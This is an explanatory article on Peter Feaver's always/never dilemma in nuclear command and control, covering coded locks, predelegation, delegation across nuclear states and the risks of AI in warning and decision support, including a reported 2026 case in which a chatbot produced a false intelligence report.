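# Feaver's always/never dilemma in nuclear command and military AI

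## What the always/never dilemma says

The always/never dilemma is a problem in the command and control of nuclear weapons. A state wants its nuclear weapons to work whenever a legitimate authority orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without that authority's order. Many measures that serve one demand weaken the other, so every nuclear state has to decide how much of each risk to accept. Armed forces face a similar choice when they build AI into warning systems and weapons.

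The name "always/never dilemma" is associated with Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University who served as a security adviser under President George W. Bush, according to Duke Today's *Duke Professor Testifies on the Control of Nuclear Weapons* (2017). His book *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) traces American policy on the custody of nuclear weapons from 1945 onward and examines how far civilians control each part of the operation. His article *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (1992/93) covers states new to nuclear weapons. There was little reliable data on those states, so Feaver reasoned from general principles about what would shape their command and control systems and left the details for later researchers to check.

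Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) has to meet both demands. It includes the people, procedures and systems that warn of an attack, support the leader's decision and carry the order to the crews who would execute it. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, calls it the brain of a state's nuclear force and says outsiders know little about most countries' systems. Governments have good reason for the secrecy, since an enemy who had mapped the system might disable the whole arsenal without attacking any warheads. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability*, counted nine states with nuclear weapons and fourteen with NC3 systems.

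### The two demands and what can go wrong

The always side is about deterrence. In a statement to the US Senate, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), Feaver reasoned that if adversaries believe a massive or clever first strike could leave the arsenal unusable, they have a powerful incentive to strike first, and early in a crisis. Such a strike can succeed through preemption or decapitation. *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (Arceneaux, 2015) takes its definitions of both from Feaver's book. Preemption is a nuclear attack that destroys all or much of the force itself, and decapitation is a nuclear attack on the command centers. Decapitation can leave every missile intact but useless, because nobody with the right to fire them is alive or able to get a message through. Buying more missiles therefore helps much less against decapitation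 than against preemption.

A weak system can also make its owner less restrained. Arceneaux and Feaver (2023) point out in *The Fulcrum of Fragility* that leaders who doubt their system would survive an attack may feel they must use their weapons or lose them, which can turn a crisis into a war.

On the never side, Feaver's reason is that even one detonation might set off an escalation that threatens civilization. He distinguishes three kinds of unwanted use:

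- Accidental use comes from "sloppy handling, faulty design, or some other cause", in Feaver's words as Arceneaux quotes them. Nobody intends it.
- Unauthorized use happens when military personnel fire without proper authorization. A group may subvert the chain of command for its own ends, or a field commander on the point of defeat may fire because waiting for permission looks worse.
- Third-party use is use by somebody outside the chain of command altogether, such as a thief or a terrorist group.

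A defense against one of these dangers may do nothing against another. An officer who has the keys could still use a warhead built to survive a fall from a truck without exploding. Theft is also a realistic danger. In his chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais's *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (2013), Bruno Tertrais writes that security around tactical nuclear weapons in Germany in the mid-1970s was so poor that a small group of terrorists could easily have stolen some.

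The two demands conflict. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, gives an example for each side. If leaders grant predelegation, which is advance permission for commanders to use weapons under stated conditions, the force can respond faster, but an attack needs fewer approvals and unwanted use becomes more likely. If leaders closely oversee every step, the response slows down and the arsenal is more exposed to preemption and decapitation. Tertrais describes the same conflict in physical terms. Scattering the weapons and moving them around helps them survive and stay ready, but keeping them together and still makes them more secure.

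The political scientist Scott Sagan wrote in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the commands in charge of American nuclear weapons "have been asked to do the impossible". Political leaders wanted them ready at all times to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets, whether the United States struck first or had just suffered a catastrophic attack. They also wanted no serious accidents and no unauthorized use. Sagan concluded that the military did worse at this during the Cold War than the public knew, but better than anyone should have expected. He attributed the failures to the limits of what organizations can do, and explicitly not to incompetence.

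Sagan credits Feaver with using the phrase "always/never dilemma", and Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, credit him with the term itself. His 1992 book is the earliest use that any of these writers cites, but it is unclear whether he invented the pairing. Engineers use it too. *Always/Never*, a documentary from Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, takes its title from the requirement that a weapon always work if called upon and never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malice. The film came out long after Feaver's book, so it doesn't show whether engineers used the pairing before he did. The problem itself is older than the book. According to Feaver, policymakers recognized it early in the nuclear age.

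### Assertive and delegative control

States respond to the dilemma mainly by choosing who controls the weapons. Assertive control keeps the ability to use them with top political leaders, while delegative control gives it to lower commanders. Arceneaux treats the two as ends of a spectrum, with real systems somewhere between. Near the assertive end, a state stores warheads apart from their missiles, fits technical locks and writes detailed procedures for a crisis. Near the delegative end, crews have assembled weapons, few locks and wide latitude. Even the written procedures have a drawback, since a crisis may look nothing like the one they were written for.

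Positive controls, such as a radio link that survives an attack, make it possible to use nuclear weapons when ordered. Negative controls block use that nobody ordered. One example is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that keeps a warhead from being armed without the right code. According to Narang, assertive systems lean toward negative controls and delegative systems toward positive ones. If contact with the leaders breaks, an assertive force "fails safe" because it cannot fire, while a delegative force "fails deadly" because it still can.

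A nuclear system that fails safe meets the "never" requirement but may not meet the "always" requirement. Feaver warned the Senate about design features that make a system "fail impotent", leaving it unable to answer an attack at all. A locked missile whose crew has lost contact with the capital fails safe and fails impotent at the same time. In his chapter of the volume by Sokolski and Tertrais, Feaver gives an example from France. During an attempted coup in Algeria in April 1961, President de Gaulle ordered French officials to bring forward a nuclear test there. They kept the device out of the plotters' hands, but the explosion produced only about 5 percent of the planned yield. Feaver interprets this as a preference for failing safe that pushed the system toward impotence, though bad weather on the day also seems to have played a part.

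Talk of who "controls" a weapon also tends to blur the difference between authority and ability. As Lewis and Tertrais write, "Authority is not the same thing as ability." Authority is the legal or political right to order use, while ability is physical possession of the weapon, the codes and the keys. In most nuclear states, authority sits much higher in the chain of command than ability. Until the early 1990s, according to Tertrais's 2013 chapter, the commanders of American missile submarines could technically launch without any outside input, though they had no authority to do so. Arceneaux and Feaver use "assertive" and "delegative" control to describe who has the ability to use a weapon, so a government can truthfully say that only the president may order a nuclear strike and still run a delegative system.

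Even the most assertive state must also give crews the ability to launch at some point, because presidents do not fire missiles themselves. Narang therefore argues that all states delegate eventually and that the useful question is when. Arceneaux and Feaver have since revised the older scheme along these lines. They reserve "delegative" for states that hand over the ability in peacetime and "assertive" for those that wait until late in a crisis. They add "conditional control" for states that keep the ability centralized in peacetime but hand it over early in a crisis. A state can therefore move along the spectrum within days, during a crisis, when tension is high and information is poor.

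### Civilian control as a third demand

Feaver and Geers (2017) say in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that American policymakers faced a trilemma. Besides the always and never requirements, policymakers wanted civilians to control nuclear weapons far more closely than they controlled conventional arms.

Civilian control is a separate requirement from the never side, though both rule out a general who fires on his own initiative. The never side requires only that no one use a weapon without proper authority, and does not settle who should hold that authority. A country under military rule whose generals ran a reliable arsenal, with no accidents and no disobedience, would satisfy always and never without any civilian control. Such a case is plausible, since Pakistan, as Arceneaux notes, spent most of its nuclear history up to 2015 under military dictatorship.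 Arceneaux adds that the usual vocabulary of asserting and delegating fits such a state awkwardly because it implies that the leaders are civilians.

The third demand can make the other two harder to meet. Feaver and Geers say that some measures for strict civilian control had this effect. They don't list the measures at that point, but a hypothetical case shows how it could happen. If a civilian agency keeps the warheads and the armed forces keep the missiles, the handover in an emergency takes time, which makes "always" harder to guarantee. It also gives live weapons to people with little practice in handling them, which makes "never" harder to guarantee. Narang raises the second worry about states that delegate early in a crisis. In Feaver and Geers's account, the United States continually compromised among all three demands and never resolved the conflict between them.

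### How strict the trade-off is

Sagan's "impossible" means that no organization will meet both demands forever without a failure. This tends to be confused with a stronger claim, that every gain on one side brings some loss on the other. Feaver's wording is weaker than that. He writes with Geers that "many" measures for one side posed risks for the other, and with Arceneaux that safety measures "very likely" reduce reliability.

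An invented example shows why the caution is right. Suppose leaders can send a launch order over three channels that fail independently. Each channel delivers a true order with probability 0.9 and, when leaders have sent nothing, produces a false order with probability 0.001. The designer chooses only how many channels must agree before a crew can fire.

| Rule | Chance that a true order gets through | Chance that a false order gets through |
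|---|---|---|
| A single channel | 0.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All three must agree | 0.729 | 1 in a billion |
| Any one of three is enough | 0.999 | about 3 in 1,000 |
| Any two of three must agree | 0.972 | about 3 in a million |

If all three channels must agree, the probabilities multiply, so a true order gets through with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, and a false one with probability 0.001 cubed, or one in a billion. If any one channel is enough, a true order is lost only when all three fail, which happens once in a thousand times, but a false order is about three times as likely to get through as with a single channel. These two rules show the dilemma in its simplest form, since each reduces one kind of failure and increases the other compared with a single channel.

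Under the two-of-three rule, a true order gets through if exactly two channels pass it (3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.243) or if all three do (0.729), for a total probability of 0.972. A false order gets through only if at least two channels go wrong together. The rule therefore passes more true orders than a single channel does, and it reduces the chance of passing a false one by a factor of more than 300. The extra equipment makes better options available, but a trade-off remains because, among the three rules for three channels, any rule that is better at passing true orders is also worse at stopping false ones.

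Feaver told the Senate that earlier generations found improvements that did not worsen the dilemma. He does not say which, but the sensing devices he describes in American warheads may be an example. They block detonation unless the weapon goes through the exact sequence of spin, gravity and altitude change expected in its intended use. This keeps a warhead from detonating if it falls off a loading cart, without requiring any action from the capital when the weapon is used as intended. A coded lock adds a greater risk that the weapon can't be used when ordered, because someone has to get the code to the crew.

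The arithmetic above assumes that the three channels fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each channel's false orders come from one shared cause, such as a bad software update, that affects all three at once. The two-of-three rule then lets a false order through about once in 10,000 times, some 34 times as often as before. Requiring all three to agree is barely safer, because its rate rises from one in a billion to about one in 10,000 as well. Shared causes also weaken the always side. If half of each channel's failures to pass a true order come from a single attack that cuts all three, the any-one rule's chance of passing a true order drops from 0.999 to about 0.95. Three AI programs trained on the same data to recognize a missile attack could easily share a fault of this kind.

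Shared faults are hard to find in advance, and safeguards sometimes create them. Tertrais describes how a precaution against sabotage risked causing the kind of accident it was meant to prevent. One night in October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a sentry at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear for an intruder and raised the alarm, which set off klaxons across the region. At Volk Airfield, a faulty system sounded the alert for a nuclear attack instead, and nuclear-armed fighters scrambled for takeoff.

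People are not independent channels either. Many states rely on a two-person rule, which requires two or more people to agree on a step before it can go ahead. This guards well against one rogue officer but poorly against a bad order from the top, because both officers have learned to obey the same chain of command. Lewis and Tertrais think that in a crisis even an irrational order might go through. Tightening the rules further can backfire, through what Feaver's Senate statement calls the "paradox of control". The more tightly superiors restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to work around the restrictions to do their jobs, and their superiors may not know they are doing so.

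## How nuclear states have managed the trade-off

### Coded locks and separate storage

The United States adopted permissive action links (PALs) because it was worried about its nuclear weapons in Europe. In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited an airbase in West Germany where German fighter-bombers carried American nuclear bombs. The pilots had virtual control of the bombs, which a young American soldier was guarding. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the pilots ran out to take off and nobody had told him it was all right. The soldier wasn't sure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs. The Sandia film *Always/Never* includes this story, according to the National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (2014). The Kennedy administration later ordered PALs for the American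 weapons in Europe.

A permissive action link (PAL) separates possession of a weapon from the ability to use it. A pilot, guard or thief may have the bomb but can't arm it without a code that leaders keep elsewhere. Leaders can therefore station weapons close to the aircraft, where they are ready and easier to disperse, without giving pilots the power to use them. But if an attack cuts communications before the code reaches the crew, the crew can't use the weapon.

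That risk gives armed forces a reason to resist the locks. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, said that the Minuteman force had no locking codes until 1977. In his view, command of the most destructive American weapons leaned "much more strongly toward always" for much of the Cold War.

Two disputes over weapon safety show how the American services weighed such measures. In the early 1970s two Sandia scientists, Glenn Fowler and Robert Peurifoy, showed officials circuit boards that had burned in weapons incidents and warned that a fire could arm a bomb. According to a former colleague, military officials answered that there was "enough safety". In the 1980s the Navy turned down a less sensitive explosive for a new submarine missile warhead because the extra weight would have reduced the missile's range or the number of warheads it carried.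 Neither dispute concerned PALs, but an officer who judges a safety device by how it limits a weapon in war will also dislike a lock whose code may not arrive.

Britain and Pakistan objected to the locks for different reasons. Members of the Royal Navy argued that Britain should trust its officers, and the defense ministry said in 2007 that PAL-type safeguards are not relevant on submarines because a launch requires so many people to act together. Arceneaux, in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, takes this as evidence of how much independence the British services enjoy. Pakistan feared that American-supplied locks would disable its arsenal.

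Narang notes that modern permissive action links (PALs) allow a limited number of tries and form part of the warhead's design, which makes them hard but not impossible to bypass. Even a good lock therefore only delays use, which gives a state time to recover a stolen weapon or put down a mutiny, and it does not stop a person who already has the code. Pakistan's version requires a twelve-digit code, according to Khalid Kidwai, the general who ran the arsenal's military directorate until 2013. Technical teams at the bases can probably bypass it, and this seems to be deliberate. Feroz Hassan Khan, a former official of the same directorate, wrote that the units holding the weapons must be able to launch even if no order reaches them.

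India long used the cruder method of keeping its weapons in pieces. At least until the mid-2000s, its atomic energy department held the nuclear cores, its defense research organization held the triggers and detonators, and the armed forces had only the aircraft and missiles. No officer could steal a working bomb because none was kept assembled. But this method is slow, and it does not suit newer Indian missiles that come in sealed canisters with the warhead already attached. All missiles at sea come this way, so on submarines India has to depend on codes and procedures.

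### Predelegation

In the 1950s the United States gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. A directive carrying out a presidential authorization of May 22, 1957 let the armed forces use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or whoever was acting in his place. Feaver and Geers report that President Eisenhower told his defense secretary, Thomas Gates, that he had written parts of it himself. He also asked Gates to brief the commanders so that they would all understand it the same way.

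Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven three- and four-star commanders had authority to launch nuclear weapons. One of them was Curtis LeMay, head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers. He had argued in 1950 that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington, and he later believed that he had this authority in practice. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. A general would then have started a nuclear war on his own reading of the warning signs, possibly while the president was alive and reachable.

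By 1968 the advance instructions went well beyond defense. A plan called Furtherance provided, under certain circumstances, for "a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China" if the president was dead or nobody could find him. That October President Johnson's advisers recommended letting commanders strike one of the two countries without the other, and answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. In 1976 the government reportedly planned to withdraw some or all of the authority it had granted in the 1950s. Whether any American commander has such authority today is not public.

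The main argument for predelegation is that the alternatives are weak. American law sets a line of succession from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet, but a nuclear attack could kill most of these people at once, and few of the survivors would know the war plans. Letting command pass automatically down the military ranks would be faster, but Feaver and Geers doubt that it would be constitutional, and if links to a superior kept failing and coming back, several people might each believe they were in charge. Predelegation avoids both problems. The president gives the order in advance, so acting on it is lawful, and he can make the conditions as narrow as he likes and take back control once communications return. Predelegation also costs almost nothing compared with a communications network built to survive every possible attack.

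The main danger comes from how crews check orders. A missile crew can check only that a message has the right form and codes, not whether the president is alive. If an attack destroys Washington, a general with predelegated authority must be able to send a valid order without help from the capital. Because the attack may come without warning, he must hold everything that makes an order valid even in peacetime. He could therefore send an unauthorized order on an ordinary day that looked authorized to everyone below him. His instructions set conditions on when he may use his authority, but he has to be honest for them to restrain him.

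Predelegation cannot work with a lock whose code only the president holds, because commanders must be able to launch when they cannot reach the president. Splitting the code between two commanders would guard against one rogue general, but an attack that killed either commander would leave the other unable to act. Officers below the rank of general also posed a danger. Blair told the National Security Archive that two members of a Minuteman crew could have composed a complete and valid launch order for the entire strategic missile force.

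Feaver and Geers think the argument for predelegation is much stronger for defensive weapons, such as the nuclear-tipped missiles the United States once kept to shoot down bombers. These missiles would have been useful for only minutes, and most would have exploded in American and Canadian airspace, which puts less pressure on an enemy to escalate than explosions on its own soil. Allies still had reason to object to nuclear explosions overhead, and this particularly worried Eisenhower, who accepted predelegation reluctantly.

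Taking the authority back is also a problem. It is supposed to return to the president as soon as he or his successor can be reached, but a commander in the middle of a nuclear war would have to recognize that moment and stop.

To prepare for the loss of Britain's leaders, each new prime minister writes a letter of instructions that is kept in a safe aboard every missile submarine. The captain follows it if he cannot reach the government. The crew needs the letter only for authority, because the missiles carry no permissive action links (PALs) and the crew is always able to launch them.

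### Feaver's predictions and the test in South Asia

In a 1992/93 article, Feaver predicted that whether new nuclear states delegate control of their weapons would depend on two factors. The first was civil-military relations. Leaders with a strong, fairly independent army that stayed out of politics could trust officers with the weapons, so control would be delegative. Control would be assertive in a state with a history of coups, or one whose leaders had politicized the army to keep it in check. The second factor was time-urgency, Feaver's term for how far leaders need the arsenal ready for immediate use. Urgency rises with the likelihood of war and the vulnerability of the weapons and command posts, and it also depends on the arsenal's purpose. The greater the urgency, the more likely a state is to delegate.

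In 2015 Arceneaux tested both predictions on India and Pakistan. The two countries were a good choice because neither had a working command system for Feaver to draw on when he wrote. India was also expected to be an easy case for the theory, since its army has never attempted a coup.

Time-urgency explained little of why India kept tight central control while Pakistan, as Arceneaux classified it then, delegated. The two countries' situations looked similar. On the index Arceneaux used, which combines population, energy use, steel production and military strength, Pakistan was weaker than India, and India was weaker than China, its other nuclear rival. India and Pakistan also share a border, which means short warning times for both, and both had somewhat vulnerable forces.

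Civil-military relations differed between India and Pakistan, but the effect on nuclear control was the opposite of what Feaver predicted. India, whose army obeyed civilian leaders, had assertive control, while Pakistan, whose army had staged coups, had delegative control. Arceneaux argues that an army strong enough to seize the government is also strong enough to shape the nuclear program, and that armies prefer weapons they can use quickly and without asking permission. Feaver assumes that civilians decide how far to trust the generals, but in Pakistan the generals had largely taken over that decision.

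The result counts against Feaver's theory, but perhaps less than it seems to. He defines stable relations as requiring an army that has a fair amount of independence and avoids politics. India's army avoids politics but lacks that independence. Arceneaux himself describes how Indian leaders abolished the post of commander-in-chief after independence and shut the services out of nuclear planning. If these count as the "extraordinary control measures" that Feaver listed among the signs of volatile relations, then his theory would predict India's assertive system. Pakistan still counts against the theory, though how strongly depends on which period of its arsenal's history one considers.

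### When states delegate

Narang objects to sorting states into two categories, arguing that all of them eventually delegate. He says the timing depends on what a state's weapons are for and how confident it is in its communications.

States that delegate authority over nuclear weapons in peacetime may do so for opposite reasons. The United States in the Cold War trusted its procedures and its people enough to accept the risk. A state with a very weak command system might delegate because it expects to lose contact with its forces as soon as fighting starts. Narang thinks Pakistan may briefly have been in that position in 1999, when it fought India in the Kargil war a year after its nuclear tests and had no dedicated nuclear command network.

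Today, he argues, Pakistan delegates control of its nuclear weapons early in a crisis. It wants them to deter an invasion by India's larger conventional army, so its short-range missiles have to be usable on the battlefield. In peacetime it keeps warheads and missiles apart, under central control. If the Indian army mobilized, Pakistan would probably attach the warheads and get the launchers ready to move toward the front. After that, there might be little to physically stop the crews from firing. Any nuclear-armed submarine would also have to leave port early, before Indian forces gathered to sink it, and once at sea its crew would be able to launch.

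According to Narang, China delegates control of its nuclear weapons very late. It has planned to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating, so its leaders can keep control of the weapons deep into a war, perhaps until after the first nuclear explosions. This arrangement protects best against accidents and disobedience, but it requires a command system that still works after a nuclear attack, which no state can fully test in advance. China would rather risk being unable to fire than delegate sooner. Its newer submarines make this description less certain than it was.

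South Africa, which built six bombs and later dismantled them, falls between these cases. It planned to reveal or test a weapon if it was losing a war, to frighten the United States into helping. That plan might never have required giving the army a usable bomb.

Timing matters because the handover is itself dangerous. A state that attaches warheads to protect itself may look to its enemy as if it is about to strike. Officers also gain influence over nuclear decisions just as leaders most need to keep military action in line with policy. In 2023 Arceneaux put Russia and North Korea in this group with Pakistan. Russia has PALs but would probably remove them when mobilizing. He concludes that approaching Russia's red lines in the war in Ukraine raises the risk of nuclear use even if nobody crosses them.

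### Arceneaux's revised theory

Arceneaux's later theory uses the timing of delegation and adds Britain to the two South Asian cases. The first factor is whether a neighbor with a stronger conventional army could invade, and the second is whether the regime faces serious threats at home, such as coups or rebellion. The independence of the armed forces matters only if neither is the case.

| Stronger neighbor able to invade | Serious threats to the regime at home | Independence of the armed forces | Predicted control |
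|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Not decisive | Delegative |
| Yes | Yes | Not decisive | Conditional |
| No | Yes | Not decisive | Assertive |
| No | No | High | Delegative |
| No | No | Low | Assertive |

This changes his 2015 findings in two ways. Pakistan moves from delegative to conditional control, which fits Narang's description better. External threat also matters again, provided it is a threat of invasion. India no longer looks as endangered as Pakistan, because mountains protect it from China and its forces outmatch Pakistan's. Pakistan lost half the country in the 1971 war, and its main cities and roads lie close to the Indian border. Khan told Arceneaux that India could break through decisively within one to two weeks. The threat of invasion pushes Pakistan to delegate, while fear of coups and extremists pushes it to centralize. Conditional control is a compromise between the two.

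Britain helps to separate the possible causes of delegation. The Channel and its NATO allies lay between it and the Soviet army, and its government was secure, so the theory explains British delegation by the wide independence of the armed forces. From 1948, a committee made up entirely of senior officers planned how the forces would hold the weapons. Vulnerability to a Soviet nuclear strike cannot be the main reason, because delegation began before leaders feared for the bombers and continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. Doctrine cannot explain it either, because India and Britain both plan to use nuclear weapons late, yet India delegates late and Britain delegates in peacetime.

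Britain also supports Feaver's theory, which predicted that a strong, independent army that stays out of politics would lead to delegation. Arceneaux's theory gets nine of its ten cases right, but he had access to those histories when he built it. Feaver made his predictions before the evidence from South Asia existed, which is a harder test. Arceneaux's theory will not face a similar test until another state builds nuclear weapons.

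### Whether small arsenals are easier to control

Feaver's predictions were part of a wider debate in the 1990s over whether the spread of nuclear weapons was dangerous. Optimists held that new nuclear states had every reason to keep their weapons secure. Jordan Seng supported them in his 1997 article *Less Is More*, arguing that command and control is easier for minor nuclear states because their arsenals are small. Feaver (1997) replied in the same issue of *Security Studies* with *Neooptimists and the enduring problem of nuclear proliferation*. He sided with the pessimists, who stressed that failures of command in new nuclear states could lead to accidental or unauthorized use.

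South Africa fits Seng's claim well. Because it had only six bombs, it could require political, military and scientific representatives to take part before anyone assembled a weapon, a rule that would be unworkable with thousands of weapons on constant alert. But South Africa never had to run this system under attack.

A first strike is more likely to wipe out a small arsenal than a large one. If a strike destroys each weapon with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a state with 100 weapons has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of losing them all (0.9^100), while a state with ten has about a 35 percent chance. The state with ten can watch over each weapon more closely in peacetime, but it has far more reason to scatter them and let crews fire on their own once war seems near.

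This problem is worse for the many small nuclear states that cannot afford the backup communications that would let leaders wait before giving crews the ability to fire. Narang mentions rumors that North Korea at one point relied on its cell phone network for nuclear command, which an enemy would probably jam as soon as a crisis began. If so, Kim Jong Un would have good reason to give his crews that ability before he lost the means to reach them.

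## AI in nuclear warning and advice

Locks, separate storage and predelegation affect who can fire a nuclear weapon, but they don't help a leader judge whether an attack is really under way. Leaders depend on sensors, analysts and advisers for that judgment, and AI is more likely to influence a nuclear decision through them than through direct control of a launch.

### Authorized launches on a false warning

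The never side forbids accidental use and use without proper authority. Suppose a warning system reports an attack that isn't happening, and the president believes it and orders retaliation. The order is lawful, its codes are valid, the crews obey and the warheads work as designed. This launch fits none of Feaver's three kinds of unwanted use. It is closest to an accident, but the president orders it intentionally, in the mistaken belief that the country is under attack.

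Most never-side safeguards can't stop a leader's order based on a false warning, because they apply below the leader in the chain of command. A permissive action link unlocks the weapon when the right code is entered, and a two-person rule lets a valid order through, whether the warning was true or false. Some always-side measures add to the danger, since a network that carries every valid order will also carry a mistaken one. Widening the definition of "never" to cover use on false information would be easier than meeting the wider requirement, which depends on how good the information is and how long the leader has to question it.

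Under launch on warning, a state fires before the incoming missiles land. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that this can leave leaders only minutes to decide, while in other situations they may have days or weeks. A state whose weapons and communications can survive a first strike can wait for proof of an attack. Making a force harder to destroy therefore helps with both sides of the dilemma, because it keeps weapons usable after an attack and makes a mistaken launch less likely.

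The best-known false alarm came in 1983, when a computerized Soviet warning system reported an American missile launch. Keating (2026) recounts in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly believed the report was false and took the risk of not alerting his superiors. Nobody can know whether Soviet leaders would have launched if he had passed the alarm on, but any launch they ordered would have been authorized. If Petrov had been wrong, his silence would have used up some of the little time they had to respond, which would have been a failure on the always side.

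### How much an alarm proves

Because nuclear attacks are so rare, most alarms from even a good warning system could be false. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and that the system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. Over a million days, there would be about 10 attacks, nearly all of them detected, and about 100 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of alarms would be real. If AI cut the number of false alarms to about 10, that share would rise to about 50 percent.

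The answer also depends on the political situation. The table keeps the detection rate at 99 percent and changes the other two numbers.

| Situation | Chance of attack on a given day | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 in 100,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | 9 percent |
| Ordinary day, better system | 1 in 100,000 | 1 day in 100,000 | 50 percent |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | 91 percent |
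| Crisis with more false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 day in 1,000 | 50 percent |

The same alarm is far more likely to be real in a crisis. But a crisis may also bring troop movements, missile exercises and jamming that confuse the sensors. If false alarms become ten times as common, the odds that the alarm is real fall back to even.

Better detection does little to solve this. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 99.9 percent would help the always side by cutting missed attacks by 90 percent. But an alarm on an ordinary day would still be real only about 9 percent of the time. For that alarm to be right 99 percent of the time, false alarms would have to fall to 1 day in 10 million, or about once in 27,000 years, a rate nobody could confirm from experience.

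These figures leave out the person who reads the alarm. Suppose an officer recognizes nine out of ten false alarms and passes on every real one. With the original system, a false alarm reaches the leader on 1 day in 100,000. If AI cuts the system's false alarms by 90 percent, but the officer stops questioning the new system because it has rarely gone wrong, false alarms reach the leader as often as before.

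This officer shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Keating describes two forms of it: trusting an automated system's output, and overlooking signs of trouble that the system hasn't flagged. In a warning center, the first could lead officers to accept a false alarm and the second could lead them to miss a real attack, so automation bias threatens both sides of the dilemma. Keating cites a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* about Lavender, an AI system that picked out bombing targets early in the Gaza war. Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its choices, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time.

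### From sensor to leader

Warnings start with satellites and radars. AI could help them detect a faint or unusual launch sooner, which would help the always side by giving the leader more time. But no one has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, so engineers have to train the software on tests and simulations, and a situation missing from both could produce a false alarm. Faults shared between sensors add to the risk, as in the three-channel example. An enemy who can tamper with the sensors' data could also create an alarm or hide an attack.

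Analysts then compare the warning with other intelligence. A warning of an attack would look suspicious if there were no signs of preparation or a political crisis, and AI can search far more material for such signs than people can. But Shanahan warns that a flawed model or deliberate manipulation could pass errors from one connected system to the next, and that small errors could have disproportionate effects. Two reports may seem to confirm each other when both rest on the same faulty output.

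Such an error is hard to trace because so many systems are connected. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many more conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could. Shanahan is particularly concerned that people making nuclear decisions may not know that AI has shaped their picture of events.

Next, advisers present the leader with an assessment and a set of options. AI could compare those options within minutes, which would help if the leader otherwise had to choose from a plan that nobody had time to adapt. Automation bias is probably most dangerous here, because people who are stressed and short of time are less likely to check the AI's output. An enemy could exploit the same pressure with faked audio or video of a political or military leader.

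If the leader decides to fire, the order has to reach the crews. Software that routes orders around destroyed or jammed links would make decapitation harder. It would also need broad access to the network that carries launch orders, and with that access a fault or an intruder could delay or alter an order. Shanahan sees a related problem with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks across several systems with little supervision. He expects that enforcing prohibitions on them will be much harder than directing them to a task.

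An enemy's use of AI for surveillance could also raise the risk that a country launches by mistake. Submarines and mobile launchers survive a first strike because they are hard to find. If an enemy could reliably track them with AI, their owner would have more reason to fire on warning, without waiting for proof of an attack, or to hand over control early.

### American plans in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", but that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Shanahan, who quotes this testimony, nevertheless wrote that September that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Both statements can be true if the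 AI only prepares information for the people who follow those procedures. Cotton's assurance, like the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi on human control of launches, concerns who decides and does not limit how far AI may shape what that person knows.

Shanahan considered the use of AI in systems adjacent to nuclear command almost certain, and American policy has since made it more likely. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to speed up military use of AI. It aims to give leading AI models to three million civilian and military personnel, at every level of classification. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* cites officials who told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. The strategy lets analysts far from nuclear command use chatbots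 on secret material that commanders may later act on, although it is not specifically about nuclear weapons.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on September 18 in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources.

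An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked an AI chatbot to analyze the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which quotes the CNN story, the analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, which went up the chain of command.

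The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that planes were in the air. According to the CNN text in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials looked more closely at the report only shortly before the operation and found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The military then called the operation off. Keating points out that it is unclear from the CNN story how officials discovered the error. A routine check may have worked as intended, or somebody may simply have become suspicious in time.

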